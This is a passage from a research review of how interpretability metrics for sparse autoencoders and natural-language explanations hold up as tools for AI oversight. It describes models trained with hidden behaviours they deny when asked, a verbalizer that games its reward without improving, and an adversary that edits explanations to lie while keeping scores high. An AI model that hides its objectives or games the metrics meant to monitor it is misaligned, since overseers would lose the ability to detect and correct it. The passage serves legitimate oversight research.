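But a fuzzing test can be easy to pass without reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents. The software marks the most active tokens in passages that activate the latent, and random tokens in passages that don't. Because of how it sets the number of random marks, inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9. A rule that only counted marks got 96.9% right, averaged over active and inactive passages,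 while language models that read the descriptions got 83.8%. Chen had given this rule the number of marks on inactive passages. A similar rule without that number still got 90.2% right on 500 new latents, but it had no clear advantage on another model's SAE.

The language models did not seem to be counting marks, so this shortcut doesn't explain their scores. Descriptions also helped in a fairer test on ordinary passages, where one scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when it was given the right description and 0.01 with a shuffled one. Chen's result mainly undermines the level of a score, since 84% is not good when counting marks gets 97%, but it does not show that published rankings are wrong.

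Even latents from an untrained model can score well. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the interpretability and reconstruction scores were both similar to those for trained models. A random network still passes on information about its input words, so some of these latents may respond to particular words, but they can't reveal anything the model has learned.

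The scores also depend on details of the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the source of the text, the random selection of passages, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. For simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, the random selection of passages accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE's design for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but on three of the four versions of the score, the ten best latents from two different selections overlapped about as much as they would by chance. Using these scores to choose latents for a monitor may therefore be almost the same as choosing at random.

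Fuzzing was the least reliable version, although it had agreed with people better than detection did. Even paraphrasing a description changed its scores. The small share for SAE design is harder to interpret, because the three designs may be about equally interpretable, and then no good metric would separate them.

### The SAEBench audit

Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* shows how to test a metric properly. Chanin ran the SAEBench metrics repeatedly on the same SAE, compared some of them with true quality on synthetic data, and tracked them as SAEs trained. Chanin advises against two of the metrics, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which each failed more than one of these checks. Both remove a fixed number of latents, SCR to correct a biased classifier and TPP to test whether different concepts use separate latents.

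The table gives the noise for four measures on one SAE. The last column shows how much two SAEs' scores must differ, with one run each, before the difference is likely to be real.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

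An SAE would have to score nearly twice the average on TPP for a single run to show that it was better. SCR is less noisy, but it can give better SAEs lower scores. On synthetic data, its rank correlation with how well the latents matched the true features was 0.65 with ten latents removed and −0.64 with 500 removed. The correlation for TPP with ten latents removed was −0.03. With 500 latents removed, both scores also fell over the course of training SAEs on a real model, as if training had made them worse.

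The remaining measures were better but were still poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of the seven were reconstruction measures. The rankings from different measures had an average correlation of 0.44 when the SAEs were very different and 0.08 when they were similar. A developer making small improvements could therefore find a different SAE ranked best by each measure.

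Switching from reconstruction to automated interpretability would remove a check on the directions of an SAE's latents, as one of Chanin's controls shows. Chanin shuffled the directions among the latents, so that each latent was active at the same times as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790 because it depends only on when latents are active. Sparse probing did not detect the damage either. A causal editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and FVE would also collapse, because the reconstruction is a sum of those directions.

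### Atomic interpretable units

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that researchers have accumulated measures without first deciding what a good SAE is for. They propose that an SAE's latents should be atomic interpretable units, which an explanation can refer to without breaking them down further. This leads to five requirements. No two latents should represent the same concept, every concept should have a latent, each latent should represent only one concept, no latent should go unused, and only a few should be active at once.

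Zhang and Wang point out that most evaluations give every latent equal weight, although a few do much of the work. They define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

dominance = |latent's value| / sum of |values of all latents|

They then divide the latents into quarters by average dominance and test each quarter separately. A language model reads a description of a latent and ranks three passages by how strongly they should activate it. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and two of the seven designs did not show it, but it counts against relying on the most active latents.

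The most dominant quarter also contained more near-duplicates. In one SAE, two latents had similar directions, but one activated on "the" and the other on possessives such as "their". Adding either direction to the model's activations made the same next word more likely. Zhang and Wang call this sharding. An overseer who monitors only one of these latents will miss the cases that activate the other.

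This proposal improves on a list of unrelated measures because it states what each measure is for. However, Zhang and Wang use reconstruction to measure whether every concept has a latent, and SAEs have explained 71% of the variance in synthetic data while recovering fewer than a tenth of the features. Average dominance also ranks rare latents near the bottom, even though they may be the ones an overseer most needs to check. Finally, a dictionary could meet all five requirements without helping anyone decide whether a model is safe.

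### Nine criteria

The failures of reconstruction scores and their replacements suggest nine criteria for a metric meant to support oversight, each with a test that a metric could fail.

1. It names the question, the reader and the cases. Task-based assessment demands this of medical images, since a tool can serve one purpose well and be useless for another. Bazzani and Mossing warn that some of their own tests don't transfer to stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 can often tell from a book's text when it was written, so explanations of its activations that revealed the date would prove little. To test a metric's stated scope, another team can choose a new reader and new cases that fit the description. If the tools then rank differently, the description has left out something important.

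2. It requires the reader to reject close false alternatives. A wildly wrong account of a model is easy to dismiss, so the dangerous errors are nearly right. Denamganaï's readers could usually match an explanation to its conversation but not tell whether the details were correct, which a test with unrelated wrong answers would have missed. Zhang and Wang tested their ranking method with false descriptions that were right about when a latent is active but wrong about how strongly. It preferred the true description for all 80 synthetic features, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

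3. It reports a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of a control that lacks the relevant evidence, such as a shuffled explanation or an SAE with frozen random parts. In Chanin's audit, a trained SAE scored 0.881 on sparse probing and a random one with the same L0 scored 0.745. The trained SAE therefore covered (0.881 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 53% of the distance between the floor and a perfect score. For facts about the text, the ceiling is what a reader can learn from the transcript alone. For facts about the model's processing, a direct probe of the activation gives a provisional ceiling, since the probe may miss something too. The metric fails if the control scores as well as the tool.

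4. It gives the right answer where researchers planted the truth. SCR fails because it ranks some trained SAEs above a perfect synthetic dictionary. Automated interpretability has not faced this test in the SAEBench audit, because synthetic features have no meaning to describe in words. For tools that read language models, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, provide 56 models with planted behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the models don't admit to when asked.

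5. It reports rare and worst cases as well as the mean. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an explanation of average behaviour may miss a pathway that only unusual or adversarial prompts activate. Averages can also hide a tool's strengths. In AuditBench, summaries from an automated testing tool lowered an auditing agent's overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%, but the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. Researchers can test this criterion by deleting one rare feature from a synthetic dictionary and checking whether any reported number clearly changes.

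6. Its judge did not train with the tool. Two models that train together can develop a private code, or find a shortcut that helps nobody else. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes a small language model trained together with a classifier that had to detect 512 words from its activations. The classifier reached a low error, yet a new classifier found the words no easier to detect. Most words are absent from most passages, so the original could do well by always answering "absent". A milder risk, which *DECODE* (2026) mentions, is that a model may favour descriptions it wrote itself. If a tool's advantage disappears when an independent judge takes over, the metric was measuring the partnership.

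7. It tests predictions by intervening on the original model. If an explanation states that a hint caused an answer, then removing the hint should change the answer. Running the test on a reconstruction or a simplified replacement shows only how the copy behaves. The test for a metric is to collect pairs of explanations that predict opposite results, make the change in the original model, and see whether the metric had given the higher score to the explanation that proved right.

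8. It is repeatable and separates good tools from bad ones. Bazzani and Mossing's fabrication test was too noisy for comparing designs. A metric can also be perfectly stable and still uninformative. In one of Chanin's synthetic tests, probes with 16 latents were more than 99% accurate for almost every trained SAE, although the average cosine between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The difference between a good tool and a deliberately damaged one should be clearly larger than the difference between repeated runs.

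9. It stays valid when developers optimise tools against it, or they keep it out of training. Dingeto tried rewarding a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for making grounded claims. The reward rose, but an independent check found no more grounded claims than before, because the verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences. In another experiment, an adversary edited explanations to keep the reconstruction score high while lying, and avoided about 87% of the penalty that the lies would have cost. Automated interpretability has a similar weakness. A small scorer that Chen trained without any descriptions reached 83% of the score of one trained with them. Developers can test a metric by training against it for a while and checking whether an independent measure improves too.

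### Using two metrics to find each other's errors

Most of these tests need someone to think of a suitable case in advance. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) introduces a way to search for the cases on which two metrics disagree most.

Their simplest example compares two formulas for the contrast between a grey square and its background. One formula subtracts the background's brightness from the square's, and the other divides this difference by the background's brightness. A square of brightness 20 on a background of 10 and a square of 110 on a background of 100 both have a difference of 10, but their ratios are 1 and 0.1. If people see much more contrast in the first picture, the subtraction formula is wrong. Another pair of pictures, with equal ratios but very unequal differences, tests the division formula.

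For images, the search works like the one that produced the extreme boat pictures, starting with a noisy copy of a photograph. To hold mean squared error (MSE) fixed while changing SSIM, the computer finds the direction in which SSIM rises fastest and removes the part that would change MSE:

g = g₂ − [(g₂ · g₁) / (g₁ · g₁)] g₁

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of MSE and SSIM. The computer takes a small step along g, corrects any remaining change in MSE, and repeats. Stepping in the opposite direction gives the image with the lowest SSIM. The computer then swaps the roles of the two metrics. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021) calls the metric held fixed the defender and the other one the attacker.

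Wang and Simoncelli showed five people 200 pairs of images made this way and asked which image in each pair looked better. With little noise, people could not tell the images apart. With more noise, they agreed much more often about pairs with equal MSE than about pairs with equal SSIM, so they could easily see differences that MSE did not reflect. SSIM did better, but the extreme images with equal SSIM also had obvious faults.

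A visible failure refutes a metric, but the absence of one doesn't prove the metric correct, partly because the search may stop before it reaches the most revealing pair. The constructed images may also be unlike any that people would meet in practice. *Group MAD Competition* (Ma et al.) avoids this by choosing pairs from a pool of 94,880 distorted photographs instead of constructing new ones. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) applies a similar idea to image classifiers, selecting the unlabelled pictures on which they disagree most, so that people need to label only a few.

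Researchers could run the same contest on activations. For small errors of a fixed length, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is largest in the direction where the model is most sensitive and smallest where it is least sensitive. These directions are eigenvectors of the sensitivity matrix, and *Derivatives and Inverse of Cascaded Linear+Nonlinear Neural Models* (2017) uses eigenvectors in this way for models of vision. With the sensitivities of 10 and 0.1 from the earlier example, errors of equal length produce KL divergences that differ by a factor of 100. If KL is instead fixed at 0.05 nats, the error has length 0.1 in the sensitive direction and 1 in the other, so the squared errors differ by a factor of 100.

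Nobody can tell by looking which of two altered activations is better, so researchers need to test a metric against information planted in the model instead of human judgments. For example, they could use a model with a secret word, choose two altered activations with the same score on the metric, and test whether a probe can still find the word in each. If the probe succeeds on one and fails on the other, the metric has missed the loss of the word.

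For NLAs, selecting from existing explanations would be more practical than constructing new activations. Researchers could sample many explanations of a model with a planted behaviour, then pick pairs that have the same FVE but very different scores from a language-model judge, and pairs that have the same judge score but very different FVEs. An auditor would then use each explanation to answer a question about the planted behaviour. Only the pairs on which the metrics disagree most would need a resource-intensive audit, and the results would show whether one metric or both were wrong.

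### Five metrics compared

The table rates five metrics as researchers usually report them. Lineup gain is Denamganaï's monitorability gain when readers must rank a true account above close false ones. The planted-objective audit score is how often an auditor finds a behaviour that researchers trained into a model. "No" also covers cases where there is no good evidence that the metric meets the criterion.

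| Criterion | FVE | Loss recovered | Automated interpretability | Lineup gain | Planted-objective audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names question, reader and cases | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Requires rejecting close false alternatives | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Reports floor and ceiling | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Right where the truth is planted | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
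| Reports rare and worst cases | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Judge trained separately | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests predictions on the original model | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Repeatable and separates tools | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Survives optimisation or stays out of training | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Some of these ratings are close calls. FVE gets "partly" for planted truth because it ranked SAE designs correctly in one synthetic experiment and wrongly in others. Loss recovered uses the original model, but only to measure its average predictions, and there is no explanation to test. Lineup gain relies on known truths from transcripts and from runs without a hint, rather than planted ones. It has been tried on only two models, and its main figure is an average over conversations.

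Planted-objective audits do well overall but penalize false claims too little. In AuditBench, the agent makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right, so the other nine can be false without affecting the result. An overseer with ten suspicions about a real model would still have to find out which one was right.

### Cost, realism and conflicts

FVE takes seconds to compute, whereas a good audit takes a lot of work. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools on 56 models, with 16 runs for each combination, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The agent writes about 25,000 tokens in each one. No developer could do this for every training checkpoint. But many of the criteria concern the metric rather than the tool, so one team can check them once for everyone who uses the metric. Developers can also use scores that are quick to compute to discard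 weak candidates, then audit only the few that are left.

A more serious problem is that planted behaviours may leave clearer traces than those that arise naturally, and even the method of planting matters. When Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours by training on documents that described them, tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in models given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. When they planted the same behaviours by training on example conversations, the tools made almost no difference. A developer who tested only on the first set of models would misjudge the tools' value.

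The prompt-editing experiments by Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the gap between planted and natural behaviour is large. The kinds of tools that clearly help auditors find planted behaviours gave no advantage in these experiments, even after the researchers had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight. However, naming a hidden habit is also easier than predicting the effect of a particular edit, so naturalness is not the only difference between the two tasks. Still, success on planted behaviours is better treated as a minimum requirement than as an estimate of performance on natural ones. Failure is more informative, since a tool that misses a planted behaviour is unlikely to find a subtler natural one. Prompt-editing experiments can also test tools on natural behaviours, because an edit to the prompt reveals the right answer.

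The criteria can also conflict. Scores based on rare cases are noisy because there are few cases to test. If a tool detects a rare behaviour in about half of 13 cases, the standard error of that rate is about 14 percentage points, so a moderately better tool might not look any better. Collecting more cases reduces the noise, but the test may then depend on artificial examples. Keeping a metric out of training also conflicts with letting developers learn from it. Publishing part of a test and reserving the rest reduces this problem, though repeated use of the reserved part will gradually leak information about it.

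Explanations involve similar compromises. *From Approximation to Emergence* asks for explanations that are faithful to the computation, short enough to read and broad enough to cover new examples, and notes that a faithful account can be too large to understand. No formula can determine how much detail a reader should give up for brevity. Combining all nine criteria into a single score would therefore be a mistake, because a tool that missed every rare hazard could make up for it by being very easy to read. Some failures, such as scoring a random control as highly as the tool, should rule out a metric whatever its other merits.

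### What reconstruction scores are still good for

Reconstruction scores are still useful for choosing a learning rate or finding a bug when the design and sparsity are held fixed. They are stable, take little compute, and are based on the original activation rather than on anyone's judgment of it.

Fidelity scores are also good at catching certain failures. An FVE near zero on the activations of interest shows that a tool's output captures little of their variance, and a sudden drop during training usually means something has broken. FVE would catch the SAE with shuffled directions that automated interpretability missed, and it helped Korznikov and colleagues tell trained SAEs from partly frozen ones. A low score still needs interpreting, because some models keep predicting well after losing most of the variance in an activation.

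Reconstruction error may be most useful to an overseer when it is measured for each token. A large error on a passage means the tool has left much of the activation unexplained there, so the overseer should examine the passage with another method. A small error does not rule out the need for another method, because the small part left unexplained may be the part that matters.
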